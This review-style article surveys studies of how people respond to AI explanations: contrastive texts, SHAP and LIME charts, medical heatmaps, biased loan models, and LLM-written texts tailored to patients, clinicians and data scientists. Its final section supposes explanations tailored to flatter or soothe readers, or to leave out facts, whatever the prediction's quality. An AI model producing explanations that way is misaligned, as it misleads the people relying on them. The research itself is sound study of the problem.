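People may not prefer the explanations that teach them most. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* a survey of 698 Americans, carried out in 2022. Each participant read about one of six AI decisions: a refused loan, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, a worrying or reassuring medical result, or a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. They then ranked six explanations of it:

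- a complete account of all the causes
- a counterfactual explanation, such as the income that would have secured the loan
- a contrast with somebody who got the opposite outcome
- a contrast with the person's own past, when the outcome was different
- a short comparison with somebody who got the same outcome
- a thorough comparison with somebody who got the same outcome

Overall, people liked the complete account best and ranked it the most sufficient, understandable, useful and trustworthy. They thought it helped them most to understand the decision, although they found the important information harder to pick out than in most of the shorter explanations.

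For loan refusals, however, people preferred the counterfactual explanation and the contrast with a successful applicant. Both address the question a refused applicant is most likely to ask, and the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough.

Contrasts also did well in two other scenarios. For the late arrival, an explanation that compared the snowy journey with the person's usual one did almost as well as the complete account. For the worrying medical result, a contrast with a healthier person did about as well as the complete account.

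In written comments, 14 participants said they disliked being compared with others, and this group ranked the counterfactual first on average. Another 17 liked comparisons with people similar to themselves and preferred a thorough account of one such person's case. A bank that explained a refusal by describing a similar applicant who was approved would please some customers and annoy others.

Ahn and colleagues measured only what people thought of the explanations. Participants didn't have to use them to make decisions or predict what the system would do. Showing six explanations side by side also gives the complete one an advantage, because it leaves the least out. The comments suggest that many people also favored explanations naming a factor they already considered important, such as income for a loan. Someone who chooses explanations this way may avoid the ones that would correct a mistaken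 belief.

### A short answer to the wrong question

Winikoff's study included another foil, besides tossing a pancake, that people probably didn't have in mind. The rescue drone had agreed to guide a first responder, but its battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it did this instead of charging the battery because it was not yet at the station. That is true, but few people would wonder why a drone doesn't charge before it reaches the charger. They would more likely ask why it flew away from the responder, and the explanation left out the reason, which was the low battery. People preferred the full explanation, which included it.

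The result also depended on the measure. People who read contrastive explanations trusted the machines more than people who read full ones, but they didn't rate the explanations as significantly better or closer to the right level of detail. Their trust also wasn't significantly different from that of people who read no explanation. The machines always behaved sensibly, so the extra trust was deserved, but the study can't show whether contrastive explanations would also make people trust a faulty machine.

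### Arguing against the AI's answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026) tested faulty answers directly. The researchers showed 125 high school graduates eight problems each from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The AI, DeepSeek R1, had answered half of the problems correctly, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether its answer was right.

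Each group of 25 saw the answers presented differently. One group saw an explanation supporting the answer (E+), and another saw arguments for and against it (E+/-).

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
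| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for (E+) | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against (E+/-) | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was lowest in the E+/- group, which also accepted the fewest wrong answers while still accepting more right ones than people who saw no explanation. People who saw only arguments in favor accepted the most wrong answers, yet were the most likely to call the explanations helpful.

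Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between E+ and E+/- could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was also as high with the full reasoning (60.4%) as with E+/-. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, so E+/- would be the better choice only where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

The effect may also depend on what people already know. When participants thought they might be able to solve a problem given time, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly with E+/- and 47.4% with no explanation. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did better with no explanation (80.0%) than with E+/- (61.5%). The second comparison probably rests on few judgments, but the result is plausible because people who can check an answer themselves have little use for a list of reasons to doubt it.

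E+/- argues both for and against a single answer. The paper calls this contrastive, but it doesn't explain why the AI gave one answer rather than another. For one calculus problem that the AI had solved correctly, the case against was mostly a list of mistakes someone could have made, such as a sign error that would have led to option B. Such a list may work mainly as a reminder that the answer could be wrong.

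That difference could explain why E+/- seemed to help with wrong answers when the exercise explanations didn't. The exercise explanations could include an advantage of the foil, but they always presented the system's recommendation as better overall. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues that supports this idea. When a language model checked factual claims, showing people evidence on both sides made them less likely to accept its wrong verdicts.

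### Why the results differ

Researchers who measure opinions can rank explanations very differently from those who measure skill. In the exercise experiment, how much people learned did not correlate with how competent they felt, and correlated very weakly and negatively with how much they enjoyed the task (*r* = −0.09). People who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, were more likely to follow its wrong advice (*r* = 0.22). The people who learned from criticism of their own choices felt less competent and less free than those who saw the foil before choosing. Researchers who relied on a survey of preferences could therefore have rejected an explanation that taught people something.

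Results can differ even between two objective measures. Winikoff describes a study of self-driving cars by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary answers to "why?", but did make people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

The task also limits what an explanation can achieve. Facts about exercise carry over from one fictional person to the next, so people can improve with practice within 14 questions. Buçinca and colleagues expect smaller gains in work such as hiring, which has fewer such facts to learn. The time available also matters. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervised a system that steers ships away from collisions. They generally liked seeing its plan compared with alternatives but reported a higher workload, whereas the exercise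 experiment found no difference in mental demand. One participant in the ship study thought the comparisons could speed up reactions when several ships were involved.

How obvious the foil is may matter as much as the task. Buçinca and colleagues think contrastive explanations are most valuable when there are many possible answers, because the foil is then hard to guess. Yet Ahn and colleagues found that people liked them best for loan refusals, where the foil is nearly always approval. These are compatible if the risk of choosing a bad foil grows with the number of options. A bank can safely assume that a refused applicant wanted approval. An adviser with seven exercises to choose from can teach more by identifying the user's mistake, but it also has more ways to choose a foil the user didn't have in mind.

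## Charts and heatmaps that show why a model decided

The system that recommended exercises gave its explanations in sentences, but much explanation software uses pictures. LIME and SHAP give each feature a score, which users usually see in a chart. Like a sentence, a chart leaves things out and compares the output with something else. Readers can easily miss both choices, because the designer makes them by setting a colour scale, an order or a starting point.

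### What each display encodes

An image heatmap colours each part of a picture by its score, so a reader can see which parts affected the output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the brightest patch on a chest X-ray covers a rib, the model could be using the rib's shape, its density or something behind it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), a review, warns that heatmaps can highlight surgical staples or pen marks and rarely separate the causes of a prediction from things that merely accompany them. Highlighting a pen mark is useful if the model relied on it. The greater risk is that a heatmap happens to match what a doctor expected, which makes a fragile model look reliable.

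The colour scale can mislead too. Suppose the two strongest patches in one scan score 0.8 and 0.4, and those in another score 0.08 and 0.04. If the software gives the brightest colour to the highest score in each picture, the two heatmaps look equally strong, although the second has a tenth of the evidence.

Highlighted text colours the words that influenced a model's decision. It is easy to follow because the colours sit on the text itself, but it can't highlight a missing word, such as "fever" when the absence of a fever led to a diagnosis of a cold.

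For tabular data, the simplest display is a bar chart. The length of each bar shows the size of a feature's effect, and its side shows whether the feature raised or lowered the model's output. A waterfall chart lays the bars end to end, from a base value to the output for this case. In SHAP, the base value is the model's average output for a reference group. A force plot shows the same information on a single line.

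A beeswarm chart covers many predictions at once. Each feature has a row, and each case is a dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position shows the feature's SHAP value for that case, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low. Dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values. If the dots for high incomes lie on the right, high incomes raised the score. But nobody can follow one applicant from row to row, so the chart is little use to someone asking about her own loan.

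### A waterfall chart in numbers

Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who score at least 0.5, and the average score is 0.30. A woman scores 0.34, so the lender refuses her. A waterfall chart usually puts the smallest contribution at the bottom and the largest at the top. From the bottom up, hers would read:

| Row | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | – | 0.30 |
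| Occupation | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Age | +0.03 | 0.31 |
| Working hours | +0.08 | 0.39 |
| Education | +0.15 | 0.54 |
| Sex | −0.20 | 0.34 |

Each contribution is an arrow that starts where the one below it ended. In SHAP's usual colours, red arrows point right and raise the score, while blue arrows point left and lower it. The longest arrow is the blue one for sex, and she seems to have passed until the model took her sex into account. That impression comes from the order of the rows. If sex came first, the total would fall to 0.10 and then climb to 0.34 without reaching 0.5. The model didn't add the features in either order.

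When there are many features, the chart usually names the largest few and combines the rest in one bar. Suppose the lender replaced sex with four closely related features, each worth −0.05. A chart with room for two names would show education and working hours, then a bar of −0.19 labelled "other features". The chart would hide the largest influence on the decision because the model had split it across four features.

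The base value determines the contrast. Suppose that half the applicants are women, that men and women are alike on average in everything else, and that the model simply adds up its features. The lender could then compare her with any of three groups:

| Reference group | Base value | Sex | Other four features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.30 | −0.20 | +0.24 | 0.34 |
| Men | 0.50 | −0.40 | +0.24 | 0.34 |
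| Women | 0.10 | 0 | +0.24 | 0.34 |

All three charts are correct. But when the reference group is women, the explanation no longer shows sex as a factor, even though the model still lowers her score because of it.

### Showing people a biased model

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested how a chart's design affects what people think of a biased model. They first collected 26 displays from 20 explanation tools and classified them with 27 yes-or-no questions. For example, they recorded whether colour, bars or printed numbers show the direction or size of a feature's effect, or the model's output. They also recorded whether readers have to infer the effect and whether the display includes a base value. LIME and SHAP charts differ in many ways, so the researchers used this classification to help choose which properties to change in their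 experiments.

They ran 11 online surveys with 818 people in total, most of whom were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. In each survey, participants saw explanations of seven loan decisions by a model that used the same five features as the waterfall example. On test data, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One of the seven explanations showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and only one of them got the loan.

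The researchers measured comprehension by asking participants what the model had decided, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards yes or no. They also asked about the model's fairness and how much participants trusted it. Six of the surveys, with 438 people, compared existing displays. These surveys kept the feature order and contributions the same where possible, so that differences in the results would come from the design of the displays.

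| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (coloured table of contributions) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Ceteris-paribus profiles are graphs that show how the output would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. Readers must infer each feature's importance from how much its graph rises or falls. People understood the model least when shown these graphs or Anchors, and they also saw the least bias and trusted the model most. However, the comprehension test favoured the other displays, because ceteris-paribus profiles aren't designed to rank features.

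People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (*r* = −0.28), and perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this link. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Through perceived bias, each extra point of comprehension was therefore associated with 0.63 fewer points of trust (0.27 × 2.35).

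To test for cause and effect, the researchers made the ceteris-paribus graphs show values when people moved the mouse over them. The values gave the model's output and the direction and size of each feature's effect. Comprehension rose (*d* = 0.68), perceived bias rose (*d* = 0.22) and trust fell (*d* = −0.26), where *d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, someone who saw the values would outscore someone who didn't about 68% of the time on comprehension and 56% of the time on perceived bias. The comparison group came from the earlier surveys, so this was not quite a fresh randomised experiment.

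### Why lower trust was the right response

This model treated two otherwise identical people differently because of their sex, so anyone who noticed had a good reason not to want it deciding loans. A drop in trust was therefore reasonable, even though companies often add explanations to make people more comfortable with a system.

The second experiment supports this reading. Kaufman and colleagues trained another model to approve people at similar rates across sexes and age groups, which lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 79.0%. They explained both models with the same new display, built from features that had worked well in the earlier surveys. People who saw the fairer model perceived less bias (*d* = −0.33) and trusted it more (*d* = 0.44), so a clear chart didn't simply make people suspicious of any model it explained. Still, some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory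 because sex and age appeared in the chart.

In the third experiment, the model stayed biased and only the display changed. One version was simple, with no axes, and the other added ceteris-paribus graphs when people hovered over a feature. The more complicated version reduced perceived bias (*d* = −0.27) and increased trust (*d* = 0.20), with almost no change in comprehension (*d* = −0.07). A company could therefore make an unfair model more acceptable by adding accurate information to its charts, whereas Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail explanations had to leave out race and gender to do this.

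Self-interest had a much larger effect than any of these changes. People trusted the model far more when they thought it would give them a loan, or would rightly refuse them one (*d* = 1.26 for the two combined). They also saw less bias in it. A chart that helps people recognise unfairness may be less effective for those who expect to benefit from the model.

Colour was the part of the displays that participants most often called helpful, though some found SHAP's use of red for positive contributions confusing. Only 16 people named the base value as most helpful for understanding the model, while 52 named it as least helpful. But a reader who ignores the base value can't tell whether the chart compares her with all applicants, with men or with women.

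### Pictures or words

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted an imaginary egg cooker to make soft-boiled eggs. A Bayesian optimiser, a program that looks for good settings by learning from those it has tried, suggested values for six properties such as the egg's mass and the altitude. The suggestions were slightly wrong, so people had to improve them. Everyone cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one. The explanation showed which settings to change, as a bar chart, a list of rules or a few sentences written by GPT-4.

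People cooked 185 of 639 eggs perfectly without explanations and 344 with them. Success and the number of attempts did not differ significantly between the three formats. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because people always cooked the eggs with explanations second, but it can't easily explain why the formats did equally well. The explanations also included instructions on what to do next, and the effect of an instruction such as "leave the altitude alone" may depend less on format than that of an account of why a model refused a loan.

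Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found larger differences. They analysed results from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw highlighted data, a bar chart or a text.

The researchers had hidden an instruction in one of the bar-chart and text explanations, telling people to pick the wrong answer. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

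When the AI disagreed with people, bar charts and texts made them much more likely to change their minds than no explanation did, while highlighting had no significant effect. But people were often persuaded whether or not the AI was right. Among people with no experience of AI, those shown text switched to its suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Among people with experience, those shown bar charts switched 53.0% of the time when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. The comparison with highlighting is less reliable because participants shown highlighting saw suggestions that the researchers had written in advance, while the bar charts and texts came from a real model.

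### Feeling that a chart makes sense

Adding a caption is one way to help people who find a chart hard to read. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write captions for seven displays, including a LIME chart, a beeswarm and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. The 128 participants saw every display with and without its caption. On a five-point scale, captions raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust in the prediction by 0.26 points.

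Without a caption, the beeswarm had the lowest rating for understanding (3.11), and adding one raised the rating by 0.41. People with less experience of explanation tools also gained more. This suggests that captions help most where a chart is hard to read, but Truss and colleagues didn't check whether people read the charts more accurately. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with captions, a difference that could be due to chance, even though the example caption in the paper is about 200 words long.

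The researchers had also told the language model to present each chart in its caption as support for human decisions and to mention any known gains in accuracy. So the circuit-board caption reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which gives even someone who can't read the heatmap a reason to trust the system.

Reported and measured understanding were only loosely related in the loan surveys (*r* = 0.33), so one accounted for about 11% of the variation in the other. In the egg experiment, people were more successful and agreed more strongly that they understood the recommendations, but their scores on a standard questionnaire about how understandable and predictable the system was did not change significantly. A rise in ratings like the one Truss and colleagues found could therefore occur whether or not people got better at reading the charts.

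### Data scientists misread the charts too

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP charts. Others used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so charts of the curves show exactly how it makes its predictions.

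The researchers had planted faults in the data. In one case, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the charts at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong. One said the chart clearly showed that being 38 raised income and concluded that it "makes sense". Another, trying to compare contributions in a SHAP force plot, asked, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

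In a survey of 197 more data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered their confidence in the model, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it. Only 5.6% of all respondents could accurately explain the score axis in a chart of one prediction, and more than half didn't understand it at all. People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts.

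Participants who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deployment. But one participant with four years of experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts, while another with two months' experience questioned the spike in age.

### Clinicians and heatmaps

Medical knowledge doesn't solve the problem either. In a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 to see the AI's predictions with explanations, in the form of heatmaps over chest X-rays, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

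Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The researchers also showed clinicians deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

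The heatmap showed only location, so a clinician who saw bright patches over the bones would have had to guess that the model was using bone density as a sign of age and age as evidence of pneumonia. A written explanation that the model had predicted pneumonia because the patient was over 80 would have been much easier to reject, but somebody would have had to discover the bias before writing it.

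Later evidence for heatmaps is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and similar displays often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that used example cases or medical concepts improved both opinions and decisions in several studies.

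Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026) gave heatmaps the lowest average score of the techniques they tried. One objected that a heatmap showed where the AI was looking but not whether it was confident. Others said heatmaps highlighted the most obvious anatomy, although the areas in between were more dangerous to cut.

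Heatmaps may work better when the highlighted area is itself the medical evidence. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), one heatmap highlighted the downward slant of a patient's eyes, a classic sign of Noonan syndrome, a genetic disorder. The AI's diagnosis was correct, and clinicians who saw the heatmap improved more on that case than those who saw only the diagnosis. Another favourable study, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), used a model that adds up evidence from small patches of a retinal photograph. It drew up to 12 boxes around the patches that contributed most, so an eye specialist could check each one for signs of disease. Only six specialists took part, and three of them co-wrote the study.

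## One medical prediction explained to patients, clinicians and data scientists

An eye specialist can check the boxes an AI system draws on a retinal photograph, but the patient probably can't, even though she may have to decide whether to have treatment. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that nobody should call a system interpretable without saying who has to interpret it.

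### What differs between readers

Tomsett and colleagues sorted the people around a machine learning system into six roles. Creators build it, operators give it inputs and read its outputs, and executors make decisions with its help. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose records trained the model, and examiners audit it. One person can have several roles. When a program recommends treatment, the doctor is the operator and the patient is the decision-subject, but the researchers debated who the executor was. The doctor chooses what to recommend and answers for it, while the patient usually has the final say. If she does, she needs an explanation that helps her choose as well as understand the result.

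Labelling people by role leaves out what they know. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that a doctor and a patient can both be "consumers" of a model and still need different explanations. They described knowledge by its kind (from formal study, using tools or personal experience) and its subject (machine learning, the field the data come from or the wider social setting). Someone who has had diabetes for twenty years may know no statistics but notice at once that a glucose reading in her file can't be hers. Suresh and colleagues also separated people's needs from their expertise. Researchers usually treat debugging as a developer's job, but a patient who spots a wrong reading is helping to debug the system too.

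Researchers tried to make medical programs adapt to their users long before language models. *Explanatory power for medical expert systems*, an early report on programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, said that to explain its reasoning to different types of user, a program needs information on which parts are complex and which are important. Wallis and Shortliffe developed this work in the 1980s in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. Tailoring explanations to users doesn't seem to have become common practice. Darlington (2008), in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, cites Mao and Benbasat's view that explanations in expert systems had failed partly because they ignored the needs of different users.

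### One card, three texts

In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn one set of SHAP values into three texts, one each for a patient, a clinician and a data scientist. Their system, XstrAI, explains diabetes and stroke predictions made by random forests trained on public medical records.

XstrAI first puts the evidence on a card. The card holds the prediction and its probability, the patient's data, the SHAP values and a description of each feature, along with limits on what the text may claim. For example, the text may not say that a feature caused the disease. All three texts start from the same card, and no later step can change it. Three agents, which are language models with separate instructions, then work on each text:

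1. The Framer plans it, choosing the order of the features, the tone and any warnings.
2. The Narrator writes it from the card and the plan.
3. The Reviewer checks it and either accepts it or sends it back to the Framer, the Narrator or both, at most twice.

The Reviewer checks that the text contains no invented information, keeps the direction and relative size of each SHAP value, and describes the model's behaviour without diagnosing the patient. It also checks that the text gives no medical or lifestyle advice and suits its audience.

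In one stroke case, the Narrator's first text for the patient listed all the top features under a heading about why the model had made a positive prediction. Two of them, hypertension and gender, had negative SHAP values, so they had pushed the model away from that prediction. The Reviewer gave the text 2 out of 5 and told the Narrator to separate the features that pushed towards a positive prediction from those that pushed away. Without the correction, the patient would have wrongly concluded that both features had raised her predicted risk.

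An invented case shows how the three texts can differ. Suppose a model gives a 71-year-old woman a 64% probability of stroke, compared with an average of 50%. The SHAP values are +0.13 for her age, +0.08 for her body mass index (BMI), −0.06 for not having hypertension, −0.04 for her gender and +0.03 for her blood glucose. These are not XstrAI's own words, but texts that followed its approach might look like this:

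| Reader | Text |
|---|---|
| Patient | The program put you in its higher-risk group for stroke. Your weight and your age pushed its estimate up, and your blood sugar pushed it up slightly. Not having high blood pressure pulled it down. This is not a diagnosis. |
| Clinician | The model placed this 71-year-old woman in its higher-risk group for stroke. Age contributed most, followed by a BMI of 31. The absence of hypertension lowered the estimate, as did her gender to a lesser extent. An average glucose of 120 mg/dL raised it slightly. These are contributions to the model's output and may not be causes of stroke. |
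| Data scientist | Output 0.64, baseline 0.50. SHAP values by size: age +0.13, BMI +0.08, no hypertension −0.06, gender −0.04, glucose +0.03. The negative values offset 0.10 of the 0.24 added by the others. |

The patient's text leaves out all her measurements, as XstrAI's real patient texts did. It also mentions weight before age, although age had more influence on the model's prediction. In XstrAI's patient texts, features that a person might be able to change moved up the order by an average of 0.62 places, while the others moved down by 0.31. The order hardly changed in the texts for clinicians and data scientists.

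Musicco and colleagues defend this reordering because it starts with what a patient can act on. But a patient may assume that the first factor mattered most. Mentioning weight first also comes close to the lifestyle advice that the Reviewer is supposed to block. A SHAP value of +0.08 for BMI doesn't show that losing weight would lower this patient's risk of stroke, or how much it would lower the model's estimate.

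### How simpler prompts compared

Musicco and colleagues ran XstrAI on 208 test cases and compared it with 11 baselines. Six baselines tailored text to an audience only by prompting one of two language models to write for that audience. The other five produced one general text for everyone, in some cases with a reviewer and rounds of revision. Each audience therefore had only two baselines that produced text specifically for it.

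Three newer language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1) ranked all 14 texts for each audience. Fifteen people, five for each audience, also rated six XstrAI texts from 1 to 5. The table shows XstrAI's results.

| | Patient | Clinician | Data scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 162 | 151 | 232 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 12.1 | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Agreement with SHAP on direction (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
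| Place in the judges' ranking | 1st | 1st | 3rd |
| Readers: I understood the factors | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Readers: useful | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Readers: increased my trust | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

For data scientists, both simple prompts that named the audience beat XstrAI. Musicco and colleagues think data scientists mainly want all the values, ranks and directions, which a single prompt can easily supply. The separate planning and reviewing may add little when the best text is nearly a copy of the card.

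XstrAI had its largest lead with clinicians, where the Elo scores (ratings based on head-to-head comparisons) imply that it would beat the runner-up about 85% of the time. But the judges agreed much less about the explanations for clinicians than about those for the other audiences, which the researchers attribute to the variety of acceptable clinical styles. The runner-up was a general text, so telling a model to write for clinicians had not improved its ranking.

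XstrAI's patient texts have a more serious problem. To measure agreement on direction, another language model read each text and judged whether it described each feature as raising or lowering the prediction. XstrAI's texts scored 0.70, while those from the simple patient prompts scored 0.99. Musicco and colleagues don't explain the gap. Some texts may have reversed an effect, which is the error the Reviewer caught in the stroke case, or they may have been too vague to show a direction. Either way, a patient could have trouble working out which factors had counted in her favour, yet the judges ranked XstrAI's texts first for patients.

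The patient texts were not especially easy to read either. Their readability score corresponds to the last year of an American high school, and one of the simple prompts produced ones almost two grades easier.

The survey cannot show whether XstrAI helped, because readers saw no baseline texts for comparison and nobody tested their understanding. The "patients" were lay people reading about someone else's prediction. Their neutral rating for trust may have been sensible, since the diabetes model was right only 68% of the time.

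Other work has even less evidence from readers. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that explains predictions about heart disease and thyroid cancer to machine learning engineers, domain experts and non-technical users. A language model filled in the satisfaction questionnaire for all three groups.

### Does a tailored text reach its reader?

XstrAI's judges also received its three texts for each case, unlabelled and in random order, and matched every one to its intended audience, where guessing would have been right a third of the time. This shows that the texts differed, but a text with no measurements is easy to identify as the patient's. Studies with human readers have had much less encouraging results.

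Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-WHY*, asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to answer "why" questions for people with an elementary, high school or graduate education. A good answer to "Why is the sky blue?" might tell a high school student that sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules, and tell a physics graduate how scattering depends on wavelength. People read the answers to 400 questions and judged which level each was for. Their judgments matched the intended level about 50% of the time, and most answers seemed to be for high school. For 40 questions, the researchers also picked answers for each level from websites, and people's judgments matched the intended level for 79% of those answers.

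The answers for graduates were longer and had more uncommon words than those for the other two levels. But on a standard readability scale, many answers for all three levels fell between high school and college. The three smaller models that Joshi and colleagues tested had the same problem.

A second experiment tested whether the answers were useful to their intended readers. Adults at each level said whether an answer taught them something new and whether they could connect it to what they already knew. GPT-4's answers met both conditions about 20% less often than answers from websites. Physics graduates benefited least, finding a graduate-level answer informative for only 19% of the questions. The experiment used only GPT-4 answers that people in the first experiment had matched to the right level, so a text can seem right for an audience and still teach it little.

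Joshi and colleagues tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and gave it only a single instruction, but newer models have had similar trouble. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) had language models explain plans for teams of robots and people on a building site and a farm. Each text was written for AI experts, domain experts in finance or administration, or non-experts. Five computer scientists each read all 72 texts and chose the intended reader, a task in which random guessing would be right 33% of the time. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm, but for the texts written for non-experts, those figures fell to 36.7% and 23.3%.

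Vázquez and colleagues suggest that the plans were full of technical terms such as "Pareto optimality", which made any text about them look as if it were written for AI experts. The study's design probably mattered too, because the researchers combined every reader with every tone, length and format. Half the texts for non-experts therefore came from prompts that also asked for a formal, technical tone. Real systems would avoid that combination, so the study may understate how recognisable a well-tailored text would be.

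Readers don't always notice these choices, or rate an explanation higher when they make the choices themselves. In another part of the study, 32 people read an explanation of each plan. For the building site, 12 of the 19 who had received a "high detail" text thought it was a summary. Participants then chose the tone, length and format they preferred and read a new version. Among the 15 AI experts, 21 ratings of these three properties rose and 10 fell. Among the 13 non-experts, 16 rose and 13 fell, and among the four domain experts, three rose and seven fell.

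Writing for experts can also make a text less accurate. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), ten language models explained 2,194 concepts for the general public and for domain experts. Two other language models scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 5 against definitions from Wikipedia and a dictionary. DeepSeek-V3's explanations averaged 4.72 when written for the public and 3.41 when written for experts, and those from OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 4.73 and 3.72.

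Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to make things up when they write for experts. This is plausible, because a text for experts has more details to get wrong. But the scoring may account for some of the drop in measured accuracy, since a good technical definition can differ from a dictionary's. The judges also agreed less with human raters on the texts for experts.

In XstrAI, the texts for patients were the least accurate about the direction of effects. XstrAI's agents had all their facts on the card and could simply repeat them for data scientists. For patients, they had to put the facts into words without the numbers, and apparently lost some of the meaning. The models in Jiang and colleagues' study, by contrast, had to find their own facts, so a request for more depth gave them more chances to invent something.

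### Same evidence, different impressions

A system that tailors explanations to its audience can also use them to persuade. Wallis and Shortliffe listed persuading users to accept unexpected advice as one function of a good explanation. This helps when the advice is right, but the same tailoring could flatter a doctor or soothe a patient regardless of how good the prediction is. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that explanation design can create epistemic inequality, where some people know less than others, and can obscure who is accountable. For example, if only the clinician sees the numbers, the patient can't easily question them.

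Musicco and colleagues answer that only the presentation changes, because every text comes from the same card. This gives some protection against misleading explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani's most persuasive bail explanation cited facts the classifier had never used, and a reviewer that checked it against a card should reject it. An auditor can also compare each text with the card.

But a fixed card doesn't determine which facts reach the reader. Another of the bail explanations misled people just by leaving out race and gender. The invented patient's text above also leaves out gender, so she wouldn't learn that the model had used it, even though every sentence she reads is true to the card. Reordering the factors, or being vague about whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, can also mislead her.

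The evidence on the card can also be misleading. Musicco and colleagues balanced their stroke data by discarding most records of people who hadn't had a stroke, which cut the total from 5,110 to 498. Half of the remaining people had had a stroke, compared with about 5% of the original group. Each person without a stroke in the smaller group therefore stands for about 20 in the original. In the invented case, a 64% probability means 64 people with a stroke for every 36 without. Restoring the discarded records turns those 36 into about 700, and the probability falls to roughly 8%, assuming the model's probabilities were accurate for the balanced group.

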